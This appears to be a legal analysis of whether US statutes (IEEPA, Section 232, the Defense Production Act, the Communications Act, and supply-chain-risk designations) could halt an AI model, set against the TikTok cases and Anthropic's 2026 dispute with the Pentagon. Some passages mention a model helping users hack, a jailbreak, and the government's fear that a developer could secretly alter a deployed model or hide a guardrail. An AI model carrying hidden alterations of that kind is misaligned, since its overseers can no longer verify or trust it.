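Trump lost the 2020 TikTok cases mainly because IEEPA did not grant the power he was trying to use. Judge Nichols accepted that the government had ample evidence of a threat from China, and that judges should not substitute their own predictions about security for the executive's. But neither point could give Commerce power over informational materials, which IEEPA exempts. Congress solved the problem in 2024 by passing a separate statute without that exemption. The Supreme Court did not have to defer to Congress on whether the power existed, because Congress grants such powers.

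The WeChat case is easier to compare with *Garland*, because both were decided on freedom of speech grounds. Beeler also considered intermediate scrutiny, and the government fared badly under it. But officials had little evidence about WeChat itself, the ban was unconditional, and many users had no substitute. By 2025 the government could point to years of investigation and failed negotiation, and TikTok could survive under a new owner. Beeler's ruling was also preliminary and applied a lenient standard, while the Supreme Court's was final. These facts could explain why the results differed even if the same institution had ordered both bans.

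Courts can also block bans passed by legislatures. Montana passed its own TikTok ban in 2023, and Judge Donald Molloy blocked it before it took effect. He found that the ban likely violated free-speech rights, and Lawfare reported that he also thought it exceeded the limits on states' power over interstate and international commerce. The case is an imperfect test because states have little say in foreign affairs, but the free-speech problem did not depend on that alone.

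Congress received some deference that an agency might not. Concerns about data and propaganda motivated both the 2020 and 2024 TikTok bans. Judge Nichols held Commerce to everything in its memo and would not let its lawyers play down the passages about propaganda. The Supreme Court was "especially wary" of examining Congress's motives when both parties had supported the 2024 Act, and it upheld the Act on the data concern alone. Officials who write an emergency order therefore take a greater risk than Congress when they record mixed reasons.

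### From TikTok to AI models

A court considering a ban on an American model would find some similarities to the TikTok cases, but the differences are larger. Anthropic's Fable is a useful comparison.

| | TikTok, January 2025 | Fable, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | More than 170 million Americans | Millions of people worldwide |
| Owner | A Chinese parent subject to Chinese law | An American company |
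| Danger claimed | China could obtain users' data | Users could get help with hacking |
| Security evidence | A long public record, plus classified material the Court ignored | Amazon's private report; officials published no evidence |
| Source of the content | Mostly users | The model, in response to users |
| Way to end the ban | A sale that meets conditions in the Act | Whatever satisfied the Commerce Secretary |

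Ownership matters most, because the decision in *Garland* depended on a foreign adversary's ability to make ByteDance hand over data. The Court suggested that this foreign element might affect whether the First Amendment applied. China has no such power over Anthropic. Anthropic does collect a great deal of personal information, but the Court called data collection "a common practice" and did not treat it as a sufficient reason for a ban.

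The government could defend the TikTok ban without relying on the content of any video, but banning a model because its answers explain how to break into computers would be a restriction based on content. If a model's output counts as speech, which no TikTok case decided, the developer would have a good argument for strict scrutiny. The government would have a stronger case if it focused on what the model does, such as carrying out an attack itself.

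The stated purpose would also matter under IEEPA. If officials wrote that they wanted to keep hacking instructions from foreigners, those instructions would probably count as information under Nichols's test, and the Berman Amendment would protect them. An order meant to stop a model from autonomously attacking foreign networks would be aimed more at conduct, like an order closing the New York Times for smuggling drugs. Even that order might fail under Beetlestone's approach, because it would also cut off millions of harmless answers.

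The Treasury's rule about works that do not yet exist would be a bigger problem for an AI developer than it was for TikTok. In September 2020, Nichols avoided the issue because TikTok videos often exist before users post them. A model's answers do not exist until the model generates them, so a developer would have to rely on his December opinion, where he held that the rule went too far.

The exception for personal communications is also less useful to AI companies. Nichols counted only value that passed between the participants in a communication, so he disregarded what TikTok gained from carrying its users' messages. But when a subscriber chats with Fable, Anthropic is arguably the other participant, and the subscriber is paying it.

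*Garland* would help the government defend a prediction about a model's dangers, even if nobody had yet misused the model. But the government would still need to give a judge substantial support for that prediction. The Supreme Court did not need secret evidence in *Garland* because the public record on TikTok was so full, and officials restricting a model after a night of phone calls would have no such record. A judge might then have to choose between relying on evidence the developer cannot see and ruling against the government.

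The developer could also object that the government had singled out its model. TikTok made a similar argument, but the Court answered that Congress did not have to address every app at once and that TikTok's size and Chinese control justified treating it differently. If Anthropic's tests were right, even weaker models could do the tasks in Amazon's report, so Fable had no comparable distinguishing feature, at least for those tasks. Fable's users had other models available, so their speech claim would be weaker than the WeChat users' claim.

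If Congress passes a law for halting AI models, it could give developers a way to lift a ban, as the TikTok Act did by allowing TikTok to operate if its Chinese parent sold it. A sale wouldn't be an option for a developer with no foreign parent, but the law could let the developer restore a model once the model passed a published safety test. Courts would probably uphold such a ban more readily than the open-ended one in Lutnick's letter.

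## Could Section 232 import powers be used against an AI model?

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. It applies to foreign products, whereas Congress could aim a statute at TikTok because the app had a foreign owner. Presidents have used Section 232 on oil, steel, aluminium, cars and, since January 2026, certain AI chips. It almost certainly does not let the president stop an American company from offering a model it built and runs in the United States. But it gives him considerable power over the hardware that models need, and courts have reviewed its use very leniently.

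### From investigation to proclamation

The U.S. Code's *Title 19—Customs Duties* sets out the procedure:

1. The Commerce Secretary opens an investigation into imports of an "article", either on his own initiative or because another agency or an interested party asks. He must consult the Secretary of Defense, and he holds public hearings if he thinks them appropriate.
2. Within 270 days he reports to the president on whether the article is entering the country "in such quantities or under such circumstances" that it threatens national security. He must publish the report, apart from classified or proprietary information.
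3. If the Secretary finds a threat, the president has 90 days to decide whether he agrees and what he will do to "adjust the imports" of the article and its derivatives.
4. The president must put the measure into effect within 15 days of deciding on it, and must give Congress his reasons within 30.

The Section 232 process can take 375 days, but the statute sets no minimum, so the Secretary could report much sooner. If the president chooses to negotiate with foreign governments and gets no agreement within 180 days, he can take other action or publish his reasons for not acting.

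The president has wide discretion once he has a finding. The statute requires him to consider the country's economic welfare as part of its security, and it sets no limit on a tariff's size or duration. He can also use measures other than tariffs. President Reagan used the power to ban Libyan crude oil in 1982. In August 2026, President Trump used it to set price floors for products made from polysilicon, the raw material of chips and solar panels, according to CNA's *Trump unveils trade actions to compete with China on solar and chips* (2026).

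### Why a hosted model falls outside the text

Section 232 covers only imports. If Anthropic builds a model in California and runs it on servers in Virginia, no goods enter the country when a customer in Ohio sends it a question. The same is true when a programmer in Toronto uses the model, because the answers he receives leave the United States.

A Chinese model running on servers in Beijing is a closer case, since its answers do arrive from abroad. Section 232 does not define "article", but in *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for customs cases, held that "articles" in an older trade statute means material things. Technicians in Pakistan had made digital models of patients' teeth and sent the files to a related company in Texas, which printed the models and used them to make dental aligners. The court ruled that the files were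 not articles. One judge dissented, and the ruling does not bind anyone interpreting Section 232. Still, the government would have trouble explaining why a chatbot's answers are articles if those files were not.

A robot or phone imported into the United States with the model installed is plainly an article. The president could tax it or keep it out, provided Commerce found that importing it threatened national security.

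The government might try to use Section 232 against an American model because it runs on imported chips. President Carter tried something similar in 1980, when he put a fee on imported oil and arranged for the cost to fall on gasoline, including gasoline refined from American oil. A federal judge in Washington blocked the scheme in *Independent Gasoline Marketers Council v. Duncan*, holding that Section 232 did not authorise general controls on domestic goods. Congress cancelled the fee a few weeks later. An order to switch off an American model because it runs on Taiwanese chips would stretch the power further, because Carter's scheme at least began with a charge on the import.

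### The 2026 chip tariff

Trump's semiconductor tariff is the clearest example of what Section 232 can do to AI. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in April 2025 and sent its report to the president on December 22, according to *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced*, by the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent. Trump signed a proclamation on January 14, 2026, and the tariff took effect the next morning, about nine months after the investigation began.

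The Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) reports the Secretary of Commerce's finding that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but fully manufactures only about 10% of those it needs. The Secretary was worried about dependence on foreign factories, and his finding did not concern what AI models might do.

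The 25% tariff covers very few products. To be covered, a chip must fall within one of two narrow ranges for processing performance and memory bandwidth. According to Cassidy Levy Kent, the accompanying fact sheet named two chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Both ranges have upper limits, so a sufficiently fast chip is not subject to the tariff.

Even a chip within the ranges is exempt if the importer wants it for any of these uses in the United States:

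- data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI work
- repairs and replacements
- research and development
- start-ups
- consumer products, such as gaming computers
- civil industrial uses, such as factory robots
- the public sector
- anything else the Secretary decides will strengthen the American technology supply chain.

As a result, importers paid the tariff on hardly any of the $143.2 billion of computer processing units that entered the country in the first half of 2026, according to Hsiao (2026) in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*.

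The tariff falls mainly on chips bound for other countries. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes its target as imports "not intended for use in the United States". The day before Trump signed the proclamation, BIS made it easier to get a licence to export H200s to China. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), the tariff was apparently a condition of letting a major American company keep selling there. The proclamation also rules out "drawback", the refund an importer can usually claim after re-exporting goods. An importer therefore pays 25% on an H200 made in Taiwan that passes through the United States on its way to China.

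The proclamation also describes a second phase, with broader chip tariffs and some relief for companies that invest in American production. It required the Secretary to update the president on data-centre chips by July 1. In late August, Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, noted that no report had appeared, although the proclamation did not require Commerce to publish one. Lutnick said in September that a broad tariff was coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*). On October 23, the data-centre exemption was still under review, according to CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026).

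### How a hardware measure would affect a deployment

A tariff or import ban would not switch off machines already in the country, so Fable would keep running. Anthropic would be affected only when it or its cloud suppliers needed more servers. CCIA, a technology trade group that opposes the tariffs, estimated that a 25% duty on chips and servers would act as a 15.6% tax on building data centres and put at risk about $900 billion of investment planned for 2027 to 2031. Even if the estimate is right, the effect would build up over years and fall on every developer, however safe its models.

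A developer could also avoid the tariff by serving American customers from new servers in another country, because the hardware would never enter the United States. But the developer would have to send the model's weights abroad, and BIS would have a good case for requiring a licence for that.

The exemptions could give a president faster leverage. He could announce, for example, that a cloud company's data centres would lose their exemption if they hosted a model the government had not tested. This would be a weak threat under the present tariff, which covers so few chips, but under a broad tariff on servers it might persuade the company to drop the model within days. Whether the president could change the exemption in this way without a new investigation depends on a series of cases about oil and steel.

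### What the courts have allowed

In 1975 President Ford raised the fees that importers paid for licences to bring in oil. A group of states and utilities sued, arguing that the power to "adjust" imports allowed quotas but not charges. In *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that the statute's text and legislative history supported both licence fees and duties. The Court also rejected the argument that Congress had given away its power to make law. But Marshall warned that the president could not take just any action with "even a remote impact on imports". President Carter's gasoline fee had that kind of remote impact, and an order against an American model would too.

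Importers tried the constitutional argument again after Trump put a 25% tariff on steel in 2018, saying that Section 232 left the president free to do almost anything. In *American Institute for International Steel v. United States* (2020), the Federal Circuit held that *Algonquin* had already settled the question, and the tariff stood.

In August 2018 Trump doubled the tariff on Turkish steel to 50%, long after the statutory deadlines for acting on the Commerce Secretary's report. The Court of International Trade, the specialist court where challenges to these tariffs begin, ruled against him. The Federal Circuit reversed 2–1 in *Transpacific Steel v. United States* (2021). It held that the deadlines apply to the start of a plan of action, and that the president may change the plan later to achieve its original aim. It also let him single out Turkey.

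*PrimeSource Building Products v. United States* (2023) extended this to new products. In 2020 Trump applied the steel tariff to nails, staples and other goods made from steel. The trade court again ruled that he had acted too late, and the Federal Circuit again reversed, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Section 232 Duties on Steel Derivative Products Upheld*.

Together, *Transpacific* and *PrimeSource* probably allow a president to withdraw the data-centre exemption immediately, because Commerce has already investigated chips. It is less clear that he could withdraw it from one cloud company for hosting a model he considers dangerous. Both changes to the steel tariff in those cases served the original report's aim of keeping American mills busy. The chip report was about dependence on foreign factories, and punishing a company for hosting Fable would not reduce that dependence.

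The president might give a supply-chain reason instead, and a judge might not question it. The Federal Circuit asks only whether the president clearly misread the statute, committed a significant procedural violation or went outside his delegated power. It does not re-examine the facts behind his decision. A cloud company would have the best chance in court if officials had openly said they were targeting the AI model.

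The rulings on Section 232 in 2026 have mostly been about how officials run the tariffs. On February 23 the trade court upheld Commerce's refusal to exempt some steel and aluminium imports. In *US CIT sustains Commerce's 232 exclusion denials in major victory for Trump*, Dress (2026) suggested the decision could discourage similar lawsuits. In April the same court ordered Commerce and customs officials to give depositions in an importer's refund case (International Trade Insights, *Section 232 exclusions*). Another importer sued because customs officers had charged the 50% steel duty on the full value of its screws, not just the steel in them (International Trade Insights, *Fastener Importer Disputes CBP's Valuation Methodology for Section 232 Tariffs*, 2026).

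### Why Section 232 did better than IEEPA

Three days before the February ruling, the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. It did not rule on tariffs under Section 232. The government had relied on *Algonquin*, but Chief Justice Roberts declined to extend it. According to the Congressional Research Service, he noted that Section 232 lets the president take the action he "deems necessary" to adjust imports, and that another subsection refers to a "duty or other import restriction". IEEPA has no similar wording.

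The difference in wording is fairly small. Section 232 refers to duties in a subsection about when the president must not lower them, but the grant of power itself never mentions duties or tariffs. Justice Kavanaugh argued in dissent that Congress, which passed IEEPA shortly after *Algonquin*, would have expected a power to "regulate" imports to include tariffs too.

Section 232 also had the support of past practice, which the IEEPA tariffs lacked. The U.S. Code lists dozens of presidential proclamations on oil imports, the first from 1959, when an earlier version of the power was in force.

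Another case from 2026 suggests that clear statutory wording is not enough for courts to uphold a tariff. After losing in the Supreme Court, Trump imposed a 10% global tariff under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. The section expressly allows a temporary import surcharge to address "balance-of-payments deficits", but no earlier president had used it for tariffs. The Congressional Research Service doubted that the trade deficits Trump cited were balance-of-payments deficits. Cooley's *Trade Court Rejects Section 122 Tariffs, Appeal Pending* (2026) reports that a divided trade court held the tariff unlawful in May. The court limited its order to the importers who had sued, and the Federal Circuit then temporarily suspended the judgment.

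The investigation that Section 232 requires probably helps the government most by making its justification hard to challenge in court. Section 122 requires a particular kind of economic problem, which importers can argue doesn't exist. Section 232 requires a finding from the president's own Commerce Secretary, based on a very broad idea of national security, and judges rarely question that finding once the Secretary has followed the procedure. Commerce could investigate Fable just as thoroughly, and a judge might well accept its findings about the model's hacking abilities, but the president would still have no import to adjust.

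## Could the Defense Production Act or wartime communications powers stop a model?

The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) lets the president tell American companies what to supply, to whom and in what order. It does not require an import, an export or a foreign customer, so it could apply to a model that Anthropic builds in San Francisco and sells in Ohio. But Congress wrote the Act to get things made, and an official who used it to withdraw a product would be working against that purpose.

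### Is the Act in force?

The Act is in force as of early December 2026, but most of it will expire on December 11 unless Congress renews it. Congress has lately renewed it for a few months at a time. Most of the powers lapsed on September 30, 2025, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*. In November Congress revived them until January 30, 2026, and the annual defence act then extended them to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

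Trump signed the latest extension of the Defense Production Act (DPA) as part of a stopgap spending bill, according to the American Public Power Association. The draft text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) changes the expiry date but not the president's powers. At the end of November, another stopgap lasting into February or March looked likely, as Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*. It would presumably extend the DPA too.

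If the Act lapsed, only four sections would remain in effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). These include the sections on voluntary agreements between companies and on foreign investment, but not the powers to give companies orders.

A House bill would extend the Act to 2031 and let the president use its main powers over companies only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved it 41–0 in April, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). That condition would not restrain a determined president much, because declaring a national emergency is easy.

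### What the president can order

Title I of the Act gives the president two powers over companies. Under the priorities power, the president can make a company accept a defence order and fill it before other orders. Agencies use this power regularly, including for software. Rozenshtein (2026) explained in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that applying it to Anthropic would give the government priority access to the same model everyone else gets. Other customers might get slower service, but they would still have the model.

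The allocation power goes further. It lets the president decide who gets materials, services and facilities, how much and on what terms, based on what he thinks national defence requires. During the Korean War, the government used this power to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian producers. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, found that presidents had barely used it since.

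To protect civilian markets, Congress requires the president to make two findings before controlling the general distribution of a material. The first is that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defence. The second is that meeting defence needs any other way would disrupt civilian supply badly enough to cause "appreciable hardship". The Congressional Research Service describes these findings as a condition for using Title I at all, but the statute requires them only for controls on general distribution. The president can therefore issue an ordinary priority order without them, but would probably need them to keep a product from the public.

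Title VII lets the government demand reports and inspect a company's records, premises and property to administer the Act or to study whether American industry can support the national defense.

All these powers depend on the Act's definition of "national defense". Congress expanded it to include energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994 and, after the September 11 attacks, the protection of critical infrastructure (Mehra, 2025, *Executive Orders on AI*). The Act defines critical infrastructure to include "cyber-based" systems, so the government could argue that protecting the power grid from hackers is a defense purpose.

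Even so, presidents have nearly always used the Act to get more of something. President Ford used it to speed up the Trans-Alaska Pipeline, and President Biden used it to get ingredients to makers of baby formula. When the pandemic threatened to close meat-processing plants in 2020, President Trump used it to keep them open. He invoked it for munitions on June 11, 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. The next day his administration used export law to restrict Fable. In October he used the Act again to raise oil production, as Jeyaretnam (2026) reported in *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*.

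### Biden's reporting rule

The government first used the DPA on AI developers to demand information. In October 2023, Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which relied on Title VII and told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies building the most powerful models. The companies had to describe their training activities, say who held the model's weights and how the weights were protected, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations.

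In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring regular reports from AI developers, but Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, before the rule became final. No court ruled on whether the DPA allowed the government to require these reports.

The Center for American Progress' *The White House*, written while the order was in force, argued that Biden could have gone further. It noted that Title VII does not limit the reports to future models and that the president could make one-off demands for information the order did not mention.

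Mehra thought Biden's order already went too far. Title VII ties information gathering to the purposes of the Act, which are to ensure the country has the goods and services its defence needs. The order also mentioned fraud, discrimination and lost jobs, and AI was not in short supply. She would have accepted a narrower order aimed at specific foreign threats, such as one requiring companies to disclose security flaws that an adversary could exploit.

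Mehra's objection is stronger against some of Biden's stated purposes than against the reports themselves. Testing whether a model can break into a power company's network is obviously connected to protecting critical infrastructure. Title VII separately authorises studies of the industrial base, and the government could reasonably argue that it cannot assess the American AI industry without knowing what its models can do.

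It is less clear that officials could demand the model itself for testing. They could argue that its weights are "property" open to inspection, but Ball and Frazier thought compelled disclosure of a model did not fit neatly into any part of the DPA, because the inspection power exists to find weak points in supply chains.

Even on the Center's broad reading, Title VII does not let officials delay or block a release. The government could prosecute a company that refused to report, but could not make it wait for approval. The reports would be more useful as evidence for an order under another law, like the June order that restricted Fable.

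Title VII also allows competitors, with the government's approval, to make agreements that antitrust law might otherwise forbid. Developers might use such an agreement to hold back models with dangerous hacking abilities until companies had fixed their software. The section that allows these agreements is one of those that never expire, but the government cannot make anyone join one.

### Hegseth's threat

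The other AI episode involved Title I and was much more coercive. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to use the DPA unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Anthropic's contract barred the use of its Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon had agreed to those limits, but in January Hegseth directed that its AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

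Rozenshtein wrote that the legal answer depended on what Hegseth was demanding. If Hegseth wanted the existing model without the contractual limits, the government could argue that this was the same product on different terms. Anthropic could reply that unrestricted Claude was a product it did not sell. Commerce's regulations normally let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its usual terms, although Commerce can direct otherwise. Charlie Bullock, who had studied how the DPA applies to AI, thought neither side had "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thought the broad wording of the allocation power arguably favoured the government.

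The Pentagon would have had more trouble if it had ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safeguards, since the result would look like a new product. Some agencies believe the DPA can force companies to make things they do not ordinarily supply, but Baker thought Congress would have needed to grant that power clearly and had not. Rozenshtein compared such an order to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of those requests, though the government was relying on a much vaguer statute than the DPA.

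Hegseth did not carry out the threat and instead had the Pentagon declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein had already noted that the two positions were hard to reconcile, because a DPA order implies that the military badly needs the company's product.

The dispute was about compelling supply, so it has little direct bearing on a shutdown. But if the allocation power lets the government rewrite the terms of Anthropic's sales to the Pentagon, a government lawyer might argue that it also lets the government set terms for sales to everyone else.

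### Reserving the computers

The best argument for halting a model under the DPA relies on the government's power over the machines that run it. A frontier model needs many specialised chips in data centres. The Act's definition of "facilities" includes buildings and services related to their use, which fits a cloud company's data centre. If the president found that the armed forces urgently needed computing power, Commerce could order cloud companies to reserve it for them. Commerce's regulations also allow an allocation order to require a company to stop producing an item or stop using a facility for a particular purpose. An order reserving the machines that run Fable could therefore take the model offline, even if the order did not name it.

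The government has closed businesses this way before. In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered most American gold mines to shut to free their miners and equipment for producing metals the war effort needed more. The Board relied on the wartime allocation powers that Congress later used as a model for Title I. The owners sued for compensation, and in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) the Supreme Court held that the government owed them nothing.

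The government could more directly allocate access to the model itself. For example, it could reserve Mythos for banks and power companies on the grounds that they need it to find flaws in their systems. Lutnick's June list of approved Mythos customers looked much like an allocation, although he issued it under export law.

Both approaches depend on a real shortage. A miner digging for gold could not also dig for copper, but a bank and other customers can use Mythos at the same time if there are enough chips. Chips may well be scarce, but if the government reserved the ones running Fable, Anthropic could move it to other machines. To stop Fable, officials would have to reserve nearly all the suitable machines in the country, which would also take down other companies' models, or forbid anyone to run Fable on the remaining machines. The second order would free no computing power for the military,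 so it would be a ban on Fable.

Commerce's regulations allow allocation only when priority orders would not meet the need or would cause severe disruption. They also rule out rationing at the retail level and require officials to spread the burden fairly among suppliers. An order aimed at one developer's public product would be hard to reconcile with any of these rules. Commerce could change the regulations, but it would have to follow them until it did.

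The closest modern precedent is from April 2020, when the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the allocation power to stop companies from exporting certain masks and gloves without its approval. That order blocked sales to keep the goods for American hospitals that were running out of them, whereas an order against Fable would be meant to reduce the public's access to it.

The government would start in a better position than Truman did in *Youngstown*, because it could point to the DPA's very broad wording. But the original DPA also contained a power to requisition property, which Congress let expire in 1953. That makes it harder to argue that the power to "allocate" includes taking control of a business for any defence purpose. Rozenshtein accepted that Congress clearly authorised some compulsion in the DPA, but thought the major questions doctrine would become a bigger problem the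 further an order moved from priority access to existing products.

A judge could also ask whether the shortage was the real reason for the order. The DPA exempts orders from the APA's procedural requirements but not its judicial review provisions, so a company could challenge the order as arbitrary. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because it found the explanation contrived. If officials had been discussing a jailbreak the night before the order, a judge would have good reason to doubt that the military suddenly needed Anthropic's servers.

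Reserving computers would therefore probably be lawful when the armed forces really needed them in a war or other emergency, even if this took Fable offline. It would probably fail as a way to deal with one unsafe model. No court has decided whether the allocation power covers cloud computing.

An unlawful order might still work for a while. Commerce would send it to the cloud companies, which have less reason than Anthropic to contest an order against Fable. Wilfully disobeying can bring up to a year in prison, while a company that complies is protected from damages even if a court later finds the order invalid. Baker observed that a president can often get what he wants just by having a power he might use.

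### Could the president close the connection?

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. § 606) contains two shutdown powers, one for radio and one for communication by wire.

The radio power, in subsection (c), is easier to trigger. The president can use it after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public peril or disaster, or another national emergency, or to preserve American neutrality. He may then close radio stations and suspend the federal rules for any device that emits electromagnetic radiation. The Center for American Progress noted that the suspension power covers smartphones, and suggested that officials plan for using the section in an AI emergency.

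Suspending the rules for smartphones would not switch off a model, though. The chips in a data centre emit stray radiation, as all electronics do, but that does not make the building a radio station. The president can close other devices only if they are suitable for use as navigational aids beyond five miles. He might be able to shut down mobile-phone masts, but customers could still reach Fable by cable.

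Data centres mostly communicate over fibre-optic cables, so subsection (d), which covers wire communication, is more relevant. Congress added this power in January 1942, soon after the attack on Pearl Harbor. To use it, the president must proclaim a state or threat of war involving the United States, so an ordinary national emergency is not enough. A foreign government's cyberattacks might meet that test, but a flaw in Fable's safeguards alone would not. After that, the president may close "any facility or station for wire communication", or let a government department take it over if the owner is compensated.

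The Communications Act defines wire communication as sending writing, signals, pictures or sounds by wire or cable, and includes facilities and services "incidental to such transmission". That covers the network equipment connecting a data centre to the internet. The definition fits Fable itself less well, because the model composes an answer before the network carries it. In *American Library Association v. FCC* (2005), the D.C. Circuit held that the Federal Communications Commission could not regulate what television receivers did with a programme after receiving it. By the same reasoning, the computer that produces a message before it is sent is not part of the transmission either.

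The government could avoid that problem by closing the data centre's connection instead of the model. This would stop the service there, but it would also cut off every other business using the building, and Anthropic could run Fable somewhere else. To block only Anthropic's traffic, the president would have to argue that one company's service is itself a "facility".

Ball and Frazier thought courts would probably reject the use of the Communications Act to make companies submit models for review. An order to disconnect a data centre would fit the Act's text better, since subsection (d) at least mentions closing facilities. No president has used that power against an internet service, and no court has decided whether it covers one.

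## What did courts say when the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk?

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the DPA to make Anthropic supply the military, but then designated the company a supply-chain risk instead. This designation excludes a supplier from some or all government contracts on security grounds. It does not ban the product, so the public continued to use Claude throughout the dispute. However, Hegseth first announced a much broader restriction, under which no defence contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

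Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco threw out one designation and the wider ban. In September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation.

### From a contract dispute to two designations

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop its usage limits. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

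Amodei publicly refused Hegseth's terms on February 26, the day before the deadline. On the afternoon of February 27, President Trump used a Truth Social post to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

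Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, then wrote a four-page risk memo dated March 2, and Hegseth made the formal designations on March 3. The designations were narrower than his earlier post. They barred Pentagon contractors from using Anthropic on Pentagon work, but contractors could still use Claude for other customers, as the D.C. Circuit noted in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

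The two statutes look alike but differ in ways that mattered in court.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who may pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
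| What it protects | National security systems, such as those used for intelligence or weapons | Information technology more generally |
| Warning the supplier first | The statute does not require it | Required, except in urgent cases |
| Where to sue | Federal district court, under the APA | D.C. Circuit only, within 60 days of the notice |
| Result | Judge Lin set the designation aside on August 27, 2026 | The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation 2–1 on September 25, 2026 |

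### Retaliation for speech

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California heard the San Francisco case. On March 26 she issued a preliminary injunction against Trump's and Hegseth's directives and the section 3252 designation. Five months later, she issued her final ruling on the claims in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Summary judgment lets a judge decide without a trial when the parties do not dispute the important facts.

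Anthropic's main claim was that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing it for its speech. Anthropic had to show that the speech was protected, that the government's measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those measures. The government could still win by proving that it would have taken the same measures anyway.

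Most of the evidence of motive came from the officials themselves. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in a post, and Trump called it a "radical left, woke company". Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. Trump and Hegseth also acted the day after Amodei's public refusal.

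Government lawyers replied that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and would have seen the same risk even if the company had kept quiet. Lin pointed out that Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. The lawyers had also told her that the Pentagon feared secret changes to the model, whatever the contract allowed. She took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by accepting the Pentagon's terms.

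The government also asked the court to apply the *Pickering* test, which gives officials more leeway to act on the speech of their own employees and contractors. Lin thought the test suited decisions like ending a contract, but not an attempt to turn the whole defence industry against one company. She added that Anthropic would have won under *Pickering* too.

The government's best argument was that the Pentagon had to be able to trust the developer of a frontier model because it could not fully inspect the model itself. According to Parloff (2026) in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, a Justice Department lawyer said at the July 30 hearing that the military can take a rifle apart to check it but cannot inspect a frontier model in the same way, and that every new version could contain a guardrail the developer had not disclosed. Anthropic's lawyer answered that this was true of every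 frontier AI company.

Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". Lin thought the government's own conduct contradicted its stated fear of sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to use the DPA only days before the designation, which implied that Claude was essential. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The government later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos.

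### No warning before the penalty

Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process. Lin relied on the D.C. Circuit's decision in favour of Hesai nine days earlier. Like Hesai, Anthropic had suffered damage to its reputation and lost the right to compete for government work. The Pentagon had not first given Anthropic a chance to answer its evidence.

A warning would have been useful because Michael had misunderstood how the Pentagon's copy of Claude worked. He mainly feared that Anthropic could disable or alter the model during a military operation. Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The model does not change on its own, and the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version before using it.

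The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might plant something harmful in a future version. Lin did not consider this danger urgent, because the Pentagon decides when to install a new version and could have let Anthropic respond before then.

### Outside the statute

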